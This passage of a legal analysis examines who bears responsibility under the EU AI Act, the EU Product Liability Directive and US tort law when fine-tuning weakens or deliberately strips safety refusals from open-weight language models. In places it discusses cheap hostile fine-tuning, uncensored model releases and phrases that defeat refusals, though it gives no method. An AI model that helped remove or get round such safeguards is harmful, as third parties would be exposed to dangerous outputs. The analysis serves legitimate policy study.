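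Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it use a fixed threshold instead. For most models this is a third of 10^23 operations, the amount above which the Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose. For models with systemic risk it is a third of 10^25, the amount above which the Act presumes such risk.

A common approximation makes it easy to see what this means for a fine-tune:

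compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The table applies the formula to a model with 8 billion parameters, a popular size for fine-tuning.

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Fixed line, if the original figure is unknown | about 700 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 |
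| A fine-tune | 100 million | 4.8 × 10^18 |

A fine-tune on 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words, is 50,000 times too small to reach the one-third line and about 7,000 times too small to reach the fixed line. The number of parameters cancels out of the first comparison, so anyone who retrains all of a model's weights would need a third as many tokens as its developer used to reach the one-third line, and only a well-funded company could do that.

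Deliberately removing safeguards also takes far less compute than the one-third threshold. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning cost tens of dollars, while a third of the original training would cost far more. Fortunately, restoring safeguards falls well below the threshold too, so a firm or outside researcher who does it doesn't become the model's provider.

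Merges are harder to classify. When developers estimate the cumulative compute of a model made by combining weights, the European Commission wants them to include the compute used to produce those weights. If the same method applied to modifications, a hobbyist could exceed the one-third threshold by merging two large models on a home computer, without training anything. The Commission doesn't address this case. It also doesn't say whether a modifier's successive fine-tunes add up, and the law firm Orrick's analysis *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total in case they do.

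### Whether compute settles the matter

The Commission's underlying test is how much the model has changed, and compute is only a proxy for that. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the final guidelines keep the draft's one-third figure but call it an "indicative criterion". A modification could in principle be significant with much less compute. But in its answers to common questions, the European Commission writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third figure, which makes it sound like a fixed rule.

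Whether removing safeguards could meet the underlying test depends on the base model. Uncensoring an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model adds no knowledge and hardly changes its generality or capabilities. The resulting model also has no systemic risk in the Act's sense, because the Act ties that term to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission's reasoning gives little support to the argument that a model gains a capability when it starts answering questions it used to refuse.

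The case is much stronger for a model that already has systemic risk. If its refusals helped keep people from using it for a cyberattack, removing them could greatly change that risk with very little compute. The person who removed them could then, under the guidelines' wording, be the provider of a systemic-risk model, with all the duties that follow. No court has considered the point. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

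The European Commission admits that compute is an imperfect measure of a model's capabilities and that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. It chose compute partly because small developers can estimate it easily. The rule makes sense for documentation and copyright, because a modification that uses a lot of compute has probably also used a lot of new data. It makes much less sense for safety, because fine-tuning on a small amount of data can undo safeguards. Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg have proposed an alternative test, partly for this reason.

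Even crossing the one-third compute threshold wouldn't oblige most modifiers to restore safeguards. Their duties as providers would cover only the modification. They would have to document it, summarise the new training data, adopt a copyright policy and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. A company that retrained a model on 6 trillion tokens of Finnish would have these duties unless it qualified for the open-source exemption, but a hobbyist who removed the same model's refusals would have none of them.

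### Who answers for small modifications

Orrick's lawyers note that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for a modification that doesn't make the modifier a provider. They suggest that the original provider is responsible by implication, even though somebody else made the change. They see an exception where the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name or trademark, in line with the EU's general guidance on product rules.

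Some evidence supports this reading. Providers have to keep their documentation up to date throughout a model's life, and official forms include questions about modified versions. The Commission also says that responsibility for a systemic-risk model should pass to someone who makes a very large modification because the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen its effect. That suggests the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

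The European Commission defines a model's life cycle as development by the provider or on its behalf, and says different considerations apply when another party modifies the model. The Act also doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider about their changes. If the provider's duties covered those changes, Meta would have to document thousands of Llama fine-tunes made by people it doesn't know.

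Orrick's exception is even harder to apply to a hub, where a fine-tune normally appears under its maker's account name. If that were enough to make someone a provider, nearly every hobbyist on Hugging Face would be one, and the one-third rule would be pointless. The Commission clearly did not want this, since it says the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden.

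A more convincing reading is that, under the rules on models, the original developer is responsible for the base model and nobody is responsible for a small modification to it. Orrick's reading works better for commercial models, where the developer knows its customers and can set terms. Orrick recommends that developers require customers to report modifications, allow audits and cover any fines that their changes cause. A developer that publishes its weights openly has no such relationship with the people who modify them.

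The gap is a practical example of a problem Williams and colleagues describe, in which downstream changes compromise a model's safety features and make the rules on upstream developers ineffective. However, closing the gap as Orrick suggests would do little for safeguards, because the provider of an ordinary model would have more documents to update but still wouldn't have to repair the fine-tune.

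### The open-source exemption and safety terms

Many original developers don't have to produce most of that documentation, because the Act exempts providers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and informing companies that build on the model. Open-source providers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative. All open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

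To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for the model. The licence must let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. Apache 2.0 and MIT meet these conditions. Meta's Llama licence almost certainly doesn't, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, and the European Commission says that thresholds of this kind disqualify a licence.

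The Commission allows a licence to restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. A ban on using a model to design weapons would probably qualify, but a ban on removing its safeguards is more doubtful. It restricts how people may modify the model, and the Commission understands the right to modify as a right to make alterations without restrictions. A developer that adopted Meta's clause on safety measures could therefore lose the exemption. Orrick notes that nobody has defined which terms are acceptable and advises developers to assess each one carefully.

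Contractual solutions to the gap have the same drawback, because a licence that required every hobbyist to report modifications and submit to audits would hardly be open-source. A developer who wants to keep the exemption has more freedom to inform users than to restrict them. The information the developer publishes must cover the model's limitations, so it could include a warning about the effects of fine-tuning, though the Commission doesn't specifically ask for one.

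### Foreseeable modification of the most powerful models

Developers of systemic-risk models have much heavier duties under Article 55. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect their models from theft, and test them, including with adversarial methods. These duties last as long as the model is available, even if the developer publishes the weights under an open licence.

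Developers also can't avoid the classification by pointing to their safeguards. The European Commission thinks a model with good mitigations still poses systemic risk, which the provider must manage. The green-zone condition in the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI is based on the same reasoning.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commit to safeguards that can withstand pressure such as hostile fine-tuning, given how they release the model. For an open-weight model, this ought to mean testing what happens when someone removes the refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It might also mean filtering the training data or delaying the release.

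Article 55 therefore comes closest to requiring original developers to plan for Chain B. But it covers large-scale harm, not the single dangerous answer in Chain A, and it applies to few of the models that hobbyists modify. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table used about a fourteenth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Reaching that level would have required training it on more than 200 trillion tokens. The Commission can also designate a model below that level as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

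### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other people's models.

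In September a Commission spokesperson said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes recall as the Act's most drastic measure, but a recall would not reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

So far the Commission has concentrated on large developers. In October, Euronews reported that lab incidents were the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. There is no known case against anyone for modifying an open-weight model. Models released before August 2025, which include Llama 4 and all earlier Llamas,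 don't have to comply until August 2027.

The one-third rule also seems unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 2026, but the thresholds it describes match the text of July 2025. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or the market requires it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that includes a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for 2026, so the figures may change.

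### The ban on nudification tools

A newer part of the Act does require safeguards, regardless of compute. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The provisions, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), apply to a provider if it intends the system for this purpose, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

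The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, lists refusal training, cleaning the training data, and filters on prompts and outputs as examples of suitable safeguards. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report, including when people get around the safeguards. This is the nearest thing in the Act to a duty to restore safeguards. What a provider must do depends on how it released the system, and the regulation mentions open-source releases as a relevant circumstance. It would be reasonable to expect someone who published a downloadable tool to issue a corrected version and a warning, but not to recall every copy.

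The condition about technical modification divides responsibility between the original provider and whoever modifies the model. If people can misuse an image editor only after substantial retraining, its original provider is probably not at fault. But someone who does that retraining and publishes the result as a finished tool is responsible for it, because the tool can be misused without further modification. Responsibility is less clear when an automated program makes the change in minutes, since the change takes little effort even if its effect on the model is large.

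The ban could apply to many of the image-editing Spaces that AI Forensics found on Hugging Face, because a Space is a working application. A file of weights on its own may be only a model, which the ban doesn't mention. People who use a system professionally break the rule only if their purpose is to make the prohibited material. Someone who digitally undresses a classmate in a photograph on a private computer isn't a "deployer" under the Act, though criminal law may apply. The ban has little bearing on text models, so it wouldn't apply to either chain unless the app in Chain B also produced images, video or audio.

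### The Act applied to the two chains

| Party | Chain A: accidental loss | Chain B: deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Copyright policy and data summary; documentation unless exempt | The same; must also plan for removal if the model has systemic risk |
| Modifier | Almost certainly not a provider | Probably not a provider, unless the base model has systemic risk |
| Repackager | None in this chain | Not a provider, since compression adds no significant training |
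| Hub | Not the provider of uploaded models | The same |
| Firm or app maker | Provider of the chatbot; must tell users that it is an AI and mark its output | The same for the app |
| User | No duty if the use is private | No duty under the Act if the use is private |

In Chain A, the firm has the clearest duties, but none of them concerns refusals. Mayer Brown explains that chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark the text in a way that other software can detect. The firm could meet both duties and still give its customer a dangerous answer.

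The firm's duties would be stricter if its chatbot counted as high-risk, for example because the firm used it to rank job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks and test it, which could well reveal the missing safeguards. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one may become its provider. But lawmakers have postponed these rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products.

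A chatbot for technical questions would not normally count as high-risk. But under draft guidance summarised by Mayer Brown, a system may count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude high-risk uses. The wording of the firm's terms of service could therefore affect its duties more than the loss of the model's safeguards does.

The firm could try complaining to the AI Office, since companies that build on a model may report its provider for breaking the Act. The modifier is the obvious target but probably isn't a provider. The original developer is a provider, but it released the base model with its safeguards in place.

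In Chain B, the Act probably requires nothing of the hobbyist or the repackager if the base model is an ordinary 8-billion-parameter one. If it is a systemic-risk model, the Commission could argue that removing the refusals changed the risk significantly, and demand that the hobbyist assess and reduce it. The Commission would first have to find the hobbyist, show that the upload was part of a commercial activity, and defend a reading that its own FAQ seems to rule out.

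The Act applies more easily to the app maker, because it sells or distributes a product. The app maker has to disclose that the app uses AI, but the Act lets it offer a text model that refuses nothing, unless the app is high-risk or falls under the ban on nudification. An injured third party can't claim damages under the Act from anyone in the chain and has to rely on other law, such as the EU's rules on defective products.

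## The EU Product Liability Directive

In the EU, people injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer even if the manufacturer took every care. The original rules date from 1985, and lawyers disagreed about whether they covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces them and makes clear that software is a product. It gives the customer in Chain A a fairly good claim against the firm that ran the chatbot. The third party in Chain B has a weaker claim against the app maker. Neither is likely to get compensation under these rules from a hobbyist who weakened the safeguards, because the directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

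### Start date and national laws

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The date in the original directive was 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

A product is "placed on the market" when someone first supplies it commercially in the EU, so models already commercially released there stay under the old rules. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, so if a company publishes a fine-tune of an old Llama model next year, the fine-tune could fall under the new rules even though Meta's original does not.

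The directive works through national laws, and many countries are late. With less than four months to go before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The victim would have to use existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

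### What a victim has to prove

The directive imposes liability without fault, but the victim still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused the damage.

Software counts as a product whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, so the chatbot in Chain A qualifies. Information does not count, and the directive doesn't mention model weights. A developer could argue that a file of weights is only information, since it does nothing until other software runs it. That argument wouldn't help the firm, whose chatbot is a working program. The firm might instead argue that the customer was hurt by the information in the reply, as with bad advice in an e-book, and not by the software. The customer's better answer is that the software failed to refuse, which is a fault in how the product behaves.

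A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* quotes the law professor Andrew Tettenborn, who asks how much safety people should expect from a program that learns by itself, and adds that defects are hard enough to prove in ordinary products. Chatbots have no obvious standard either, since even safety-trained base models comply with some harmful requests, as the NICT audit found. The firm could therefore argue that nobody is entitled to expect a chatbot to refuse every time. The customer could reply that the test is what people are entitled to expect, not what the industry usually delivers, and that the base model would have refused this request. But the existence of a safer product doesn't by itself prove a defect.

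A manufacturer can't escape liability just by warning of everything that could go wrong, according to the directive's recitals, the introductory notes that courts use to interpret its articles.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for things people use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination, and companies can't claim at all. In Chain B, this means that people injured by a bomb the user builds have a type of damage that counts, but someone whose bank account the user empties with a scam has no claim under the directive.

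Courts can make it easier for victims to prove their claims. If a claim is plausible, they can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant doesn't comply, they must presume that the product was defective. They must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim can show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed wording that could make this help easier to get, which may conflict with the directive because countries generally can't make its rules stricter or looser.

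Victims may find it easier to prove a defect in an open-weight model than in a closed one. An expert could download the base model and the coding model in Chain A and submit the customer's request to both many times. If only the coding model answers, that is good evidence that fine-tuning caused the problem. The firm's records might contain nothing useful, because it never tested for safety.

### When a free release is commercial

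The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. Both the open-source condition and the non-commercial condition cause problems for open-weight models.

The directive has no special definition of open-source software for AI models, so it is unclear which open-weight models qualify. The recitals describe software whose source code people share openly and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Apache 2.0 allows all of these uses, while Meta's Llama licence restricts who may use the model and for what. A claimant could also argue that publishing weights without the training code and data isn't sharing the source.

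A hobbyist who modifies Llama probably escapes liability even if the model isn't open source, because supplying a product outside a commercial activity doesn't count as placing it on the market. Manufacturers aren't liable if they prove that they never placed the product on the market.

The recitals leave room for lawyers to disagree about what is commercial. Uploading open-source software to a public repository isn't normally a commercial supply, but it is if the supplier charges for it or collects personal data for purposes beyond security and compatibility. Under other recitals, a free product can be commercial, for example when a company gives it away in a sponsoring campaign. Google and Alibaba charge nothing for their open-weight models, but they sell cloud services and may hope that the free models attract customers.

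Januschewsky, an Austrian consultant who builds software, does not expect a free tool on a company's website to qualify for the exemption, but is unsure. That reading also seems better when applied to large developers, because a company rarely spends millions on a model with no business purpose. The opposite reading would protect some of the richest companies in the chain merely because they didn't charge for the download. Harder cases include a freelance programmer who publishes a fine-tune partly to impress clients and a repackager who accepts donations.

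None of this protects a business that builds the free model into its product. If the firm in Chain A uses a hobbyist's model, the firm is liable for defects in that model and the hobbyist is not. This is probably the directive's most important rule for the two chains, because it shifts the cost of using an untested model to the business that chose it.

### Modifiers as manufacturers

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. The directive first looks to product safety law for the meaning of "substantial". If that law has no threshold, the change must meet two conditions:

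- it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee; and
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Removing a model's refusals clearly increases the risk and presumably alters the model's performance. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, classify such removal as a substantial modification even when it takes very little computing power. They usually wouldn't classify minor fine-tuning this way unless it creates a major risk, so the coding model in Chain A is harder to classify. They also argue that the meaning of "substantial" should come from the AI Act. If a court accepted this and also used the European Commission's one-third compute figure, hardly any fine-tune would count as a substantial modification.

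A careful developer would write in its risk assessment that people will fine-tune the model and that this may weaken its refusals. Under the condition about foresight, the modifier could then argue that the change wasn't substantial because the developer had foreseen it. However, the directive also treats anyone who puts their name on a product as its manufacturer, and a fine-tune on a hub normally carries its maker's account name. A commercial modifier would therefore struggle to avoid liability with this argument.

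Modifiers also have a defence if they prove that the defect relates to a part of the product they didn't change. This works well for a refurbished phone with a new screen and an old, faulty battery, but badly for language models. A model's refusals and coding skill are in the same weights, so the modifier in Chain A couldn't establish the defence just by saying they only changed the coding part. The defence should work, though, if the base model gives the same dangerous answer, because the modification then didn't cause the defect.

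Someone who restores safeguards is unlikely to be liable under these rules. The recitals exclude people who carry out repairs that aren't substantial modifications, and a patch that works reduces the risk. But the NICT patch made some models worse overall, so a business that sells an untested patch would risk liability. The directive also allows courts to consider whether a product designed to prevent damage fails to do so, so a commercial safety filter that lets dangerous replies through could be defective.

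### Missing updates and who controls a model

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect is due to a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" and supplying those updates was within their control. A safety patch for a model seems to qualify as such an update, although the recitals mainly discuss cybersecurity flaws.

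This is the closest the directive comes to a duty to restore safeguards, but its recitals say that it doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates. Nobody can therefore use it to demand a patch before an injury occurs. It only makes the lack of a patch more expensive afterwards. Publishing a patch doesn't in itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

Under the directive, an original developer can have "control" of a model even if it can't recall copies or make anyone install a fix. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, itself or through someone else, or if it authorises or consents to another person's modification.

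Meta can't delete Llama from people's computers, but it can put a corrected version on its hub page, so it probably still controls the base model in the directive's sense. Suppose that, a year after a commercial release, someone discovers a simple phrase that defeats the model's refusals. If the developer does nothing and the weakness leads to an injury, it may be unable to argue that the problem arose after the release. If the developer publishes a fix and the user doesn't install it, this kind of liability should not apply under the recitals.

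The original developer, however, can't replace a fine-tuned model's file on the modifier's page. The coding model in Chain A is therefore outside the original developer's control under the first part of the definition.

The consent provision is more worrying for developers. Apache 2.0 expressly permits modification. If that counts as consent, every fine-tune is within the developer's control, even one that removes the safeguards. The modifier would then not become the new manufacturer under the rule on substantial modifications, and the developer couldn't argue that the defect arose after release. Google could be liable for a stranger's version of Gemma 4 because the model's licence allows modification, while Meta could point to its ban on removing safeguards.

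A court would probably avoid this result. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone else's component merely by making it technically possible to add or by not prohibiting it. A licence goes further because it permits modification, but general permission is still very different from approving a particular change. Hacker and Holweg conclude that the original provider usually isn't liable for a fault that a modifier introduced, assuming the provider no longer controls the modified model and gave users adequate instructions. A developer relying on this reasoning should at least warn users that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

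The modifier and the firm have more practical control, since the modifier can upload a corrected file and the firm can replace the model behind its chatbot overnight. But the missing-update rule adds little for the coding model, because its safeguards were already weak when the modifier published it. The rule matters more for a chatbot that was safe enough at launch and became unsafe later. It may also reward neglect, since a modifier who abandons the hub account and can no longer update the model has less control than one who keeps maintaining it.

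### Hubs and app stores

A distributor is liable if the victim can't identify a responsible business in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to an online platform only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and presents the product so that an average consumer would think the platform itself, or a trader under its control, supplied it.

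Hugging Face will rarely meet those conditions, because its pages show who uploaded each model and a hobbyist giving away a file isn't a trader. It would be more likely to face liability if it offered a model as its own service. An app store that sells the app in Chain B fits the rule better, but it can usually avoid liability by displaying the seller's name clearly or identifying the seller when asked.

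### Who is liable in the two chains

The table assumes that the national law is in place and that the chatbot and the app came out after 8 December 2026.

| Party | Chain A: accidental loss | Chain B: deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Probably not liable, because the defect arose after release (Article 11(1)(c)) | The same, unless a court treats the licence as consent to the removal (Articles 4(5) and 11(2)(d)) |
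| Modifier | A hobbyist is exempt (Articles 2(2) and 11(1)(a)); a business is liable for a defective component (Article 8(1)(b)) | A hobbyist is exempt; a business is liable as the new manufacturer (Article 8(2)) |
| Repackager | None in this chain | A hobbyist is exempt; a business can usually avoid liability as a distributor by naming its supplier (Article 8(3)) |
| Hub | Not liable as an intermediary (Article 8(4)) | The same |
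| Firm or app maker | Liable for the chatbot, including the model inside it (Article 8(1)) | Liable for the app if the victim can show a defect (Article 8(1)) |
| User | The customer may receive less if partly at fault (Article 13(2)) | Outside these rules, but the user's act doesn't reduce the app maker's liability (Article 13(1)) |

In Chain A, the firm is liable if the court finds the chatbot defective, even if the firm didn't know about the defect. It can't exclude this liability in its terms of service, and its small size doesn't limit what it owes. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the firm itself had read. Qi and colleagues published their findings about harmless fine-tuning in 2023, so this defence should fail. A court could still reduce the compensation if the customer was careless in acting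 on the reply.

If the modifier is a business, the customer can sue either the firm or the modifier for the full amount. If the firm pays, it may be able to recover some of the money from the modifier. A modifier that is a small software company can ask the firm to give up that right by contract. People who download a model from a hub don't usually negotiate such a contract, though the modifier might argue that the disclaimer in a standard licence has the same effect. If the modifier is a hobbyist, the firm bears the whole cost under the directive.

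In Chain B, the third party doesn't need a contract with anyone to bring a claim, and the app maker can't reduce its liability by blaming the user. But the third party must first show that the app was defective. The app maker could compare the app to a kitchen knife, which isn't defective just because someone uses it to stab a person. It could add that the app openly promised no refusals, and that the recitals describe foreseeable use partly in terms of lawful behaviour.

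The third party could answer that the test is what the general public may expect, not what users seeking an uncensored app expect. Courts must also consider foreseeable use, and some misuse of an AI that refuses nothing is easy to foresee. Hacker and Holweg write that liability for AI models can include a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse. The third party's claim seems strongest if the app maker sold the app to the general public without any filter, and weakest if the app was a specialist tool for security researchers. Either way, the outcome is much less certain than in Chain A.

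The claim against the app maker, who is responsible for the model inside the app, changes little if the hobbyist is anonymous or has no money. If the app maker is outside the EU, the victim may be able to sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, or the app maker is bankrupt, the directive lets countries pay victims from a compensation scheme but doesn't require them to have one. It also doesn't require businesses to carry insurance.

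Victims can still use national tort law to sue people whom the directive exempts, including hobbyists. The victim would usually have to prove carelessness, which is hard when several strangers have handled the model. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to help with such claims, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

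Tort law might also push someone to repair a model after a complaint. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew that its search suggestions were defamatory. They expect courts to apply similar reasoning to people who fine-tune AI models or make them publicly accessible. If they are right, a hobbyist in Germany who ignored a clear report about the coding model could owe damages for later injuries, even though the hobbyist would not be liable under the directive.

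## United States law and the proposals to change it

The United States has no national product liability law like the EU's. Injured people sue mainly under state tort law, which courts have built up case by case, so either chain could end differently in Texas and New York. There seems to be no leading decision on an open-weight model or a modified version of one, though early rulings by trial courts are easy to miss. Lawyers therefore have to argue from cases about other products. Some of these are quite close because they involve people removing safety guards from machines.

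### Negligence and the coding model

In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by being careless, and so caused the harm. An essay on AI output at The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, points out that without a duty the claim fails early, even if the victim could prove everything else.

The customer in Chain A, the case of accidental loss, should be able to establish a duty, since the firm invited customers to use its chatbot and the harm was foreseeable. Carelessness is harder. Courts sometimes weigh it with a rule of thumb under which a defendant should have taken a precaution if

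B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a safety test would have cost the firm $500 and a dangerous answer could cause an injury worth $1 million. The test was worth running if it had more than a one in 2,000 chance of preventing such an injury. For a chatbot with thousands of customers, a jury could well think it did.

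The modifier's position depends more on which standard of care applies. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, says the law professor Bryan Choi sees a choice between ordinary reasonable care, which a jury judges, and a professional standard, which follows the customs of AI practitioners. Few model pages mention safety at all, so publishing a fine-tune without a safety test is probably customary, and a professional standard would favour the modifier. Under ordinary reasonable care, a jury could still decide that the custom is careless.

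The customer must also show that the weakened safeguards caused the injury. To test this, an expert could give the same request to the base model and the coding model, as in an EU claim. The firm might argue that the customer could have found the same information elsewhere, or was careless to act on it. In most states, that carelessness would reduce the damages.

The firm could also argue that the chatbot only supplied information. In Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their claims because the publisher had no duty to check the authors' facts and product liability didn't extend to the ideas in a book. The case only partly helps the firm, because a publisher passes on what an author wrote, whereas the firm's own software composed the answer, and the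 customer's complaint is that it should have refused. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the companion service Character.AI proceed, as far as it concerned the app's design and not the ideas its chatbot expressed. That was an early ruling on a closed service, but the distinction between design and ideas fits a claim about missing refusals.

### Product liability and removed guards

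States also hold manufacturers and commercial sellers strictly liable for defective products, even if they were careful. Strict liability doesn't cover people who aren't in the business of selling, so the hobbyists in both chains are exempt, as they are under the EU directive. The firm and the app maker could be liable if a court treats their software as a product. Negligence rules generally govern harm from intangible services instead, according to Fathom, an AI policy organisation. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue against putting all AI in one category and expect different uses and harms to need different rules.

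The cases on altered machines matter most for the original developer. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand was injured. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the design, because the factory had substantially altered a machine that was safe when sold. The court reached this result even though the manufacturer knew what its customer was doing. Other states give more weight to whether the alteration was foreseeable.

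The New York rule would probably protect the developer in Chain B, where the hobbyist removed the safeguards on purpose. But in Liriano v. Hobart (1998), which concerned a meat grinder whose owner had taken off the guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of a foreseeable alteration.

A warning would not have helped in Chain B, because the hobbyist wanted the danger. In Chain A, the developer knew or ought to have known about the accidental loss of safeguards, and a one-sentence warning on the model's page might have prevented the injury. I think the failure to warn is the customer's best argument against the developer, although a court would first have to extend a rule about machinery to free model weights.

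A developer can also argue that it only supplied a component. Suppliers of sound components are generally not liable for a defective finished product unless they played a substantial part in integrating them. The judge in the Character.AI case let a claim against Google proceed because the plaintiff alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. Meta plays no part in integration when a stranger downloads Llama.

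### When a user commits the harm

In Chain B, a user deliberately harms a third party. A later wrongdoer's act can break the chain of causation, and courts are generally reluctant to hold people liable for crimes that others commit. In Hamilton v. Beretta (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because the connection between any one manufacturer and the criminals was remote.

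A crime usually doesn't excuse an earlier party whose conduct was careless because it risked that very crime. An app maker who offers the general public an app that refuses nothing can hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable. The hobbyist and the repackager are one or two steps further from the crime, and the original developer is further still.

Factual causation may be the harder problem. The victim has to show that the model's help made a difference to the crime, but the user could have downloaded any of several thousand other uncensored models. Unless this app did something the others couldn't, each defendant can argue that the crime would have happened anyway.

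### Section 230 and the hub

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Hugging Face is an online service, and the modifier provided the weights. If a file of weights counts as information, which seems likely, a claim that Hugging Face should have refused or deleted the file looks like a claim against a publisher and should fail.

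The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached a similar result in Daniel v. Armslist (2019). A man who was legally barred from having a gun had bought one through Armslist, a listings website, and used it in a mass shooting. The court held that Section 230 protected the website, even though the plaintiff said its design made illegal sales easier. The comparison with Hugging Face isn't perfect, because Hugging Face stores and delivers the model, while Armslist never held the gun.

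Other decisions limit the protection to claims about other people's content. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because Snap had designed the feature. Hugging Face is more exposed to liability when a model runs on the company's own computers, as with many of the Spaces that AI Forensics tested. The output then comes partly from a service the company operates, and a court might treat Hugging Face as one of its creators.

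Section 230 does not protect the hobbyist, who created the modified model. It does protect users who pass on other people's material, so a repackager could claim that a compressed copy is still the hobbyist's content. That argument is uncertain because the repackager has made a new file. An app maker whose app generates harmful text has a weaker argument for protection.

Section 230 may also discourage a hub from repairing models, because deleting a model or leaving it alone carries less legal risk. The law protects good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material, but if Hugging Face patched the coding model and published the result as its own, the patched file would be Hugging Face's content, which Section 230 does not protect.

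### Choi's argument against special treatment for free releases

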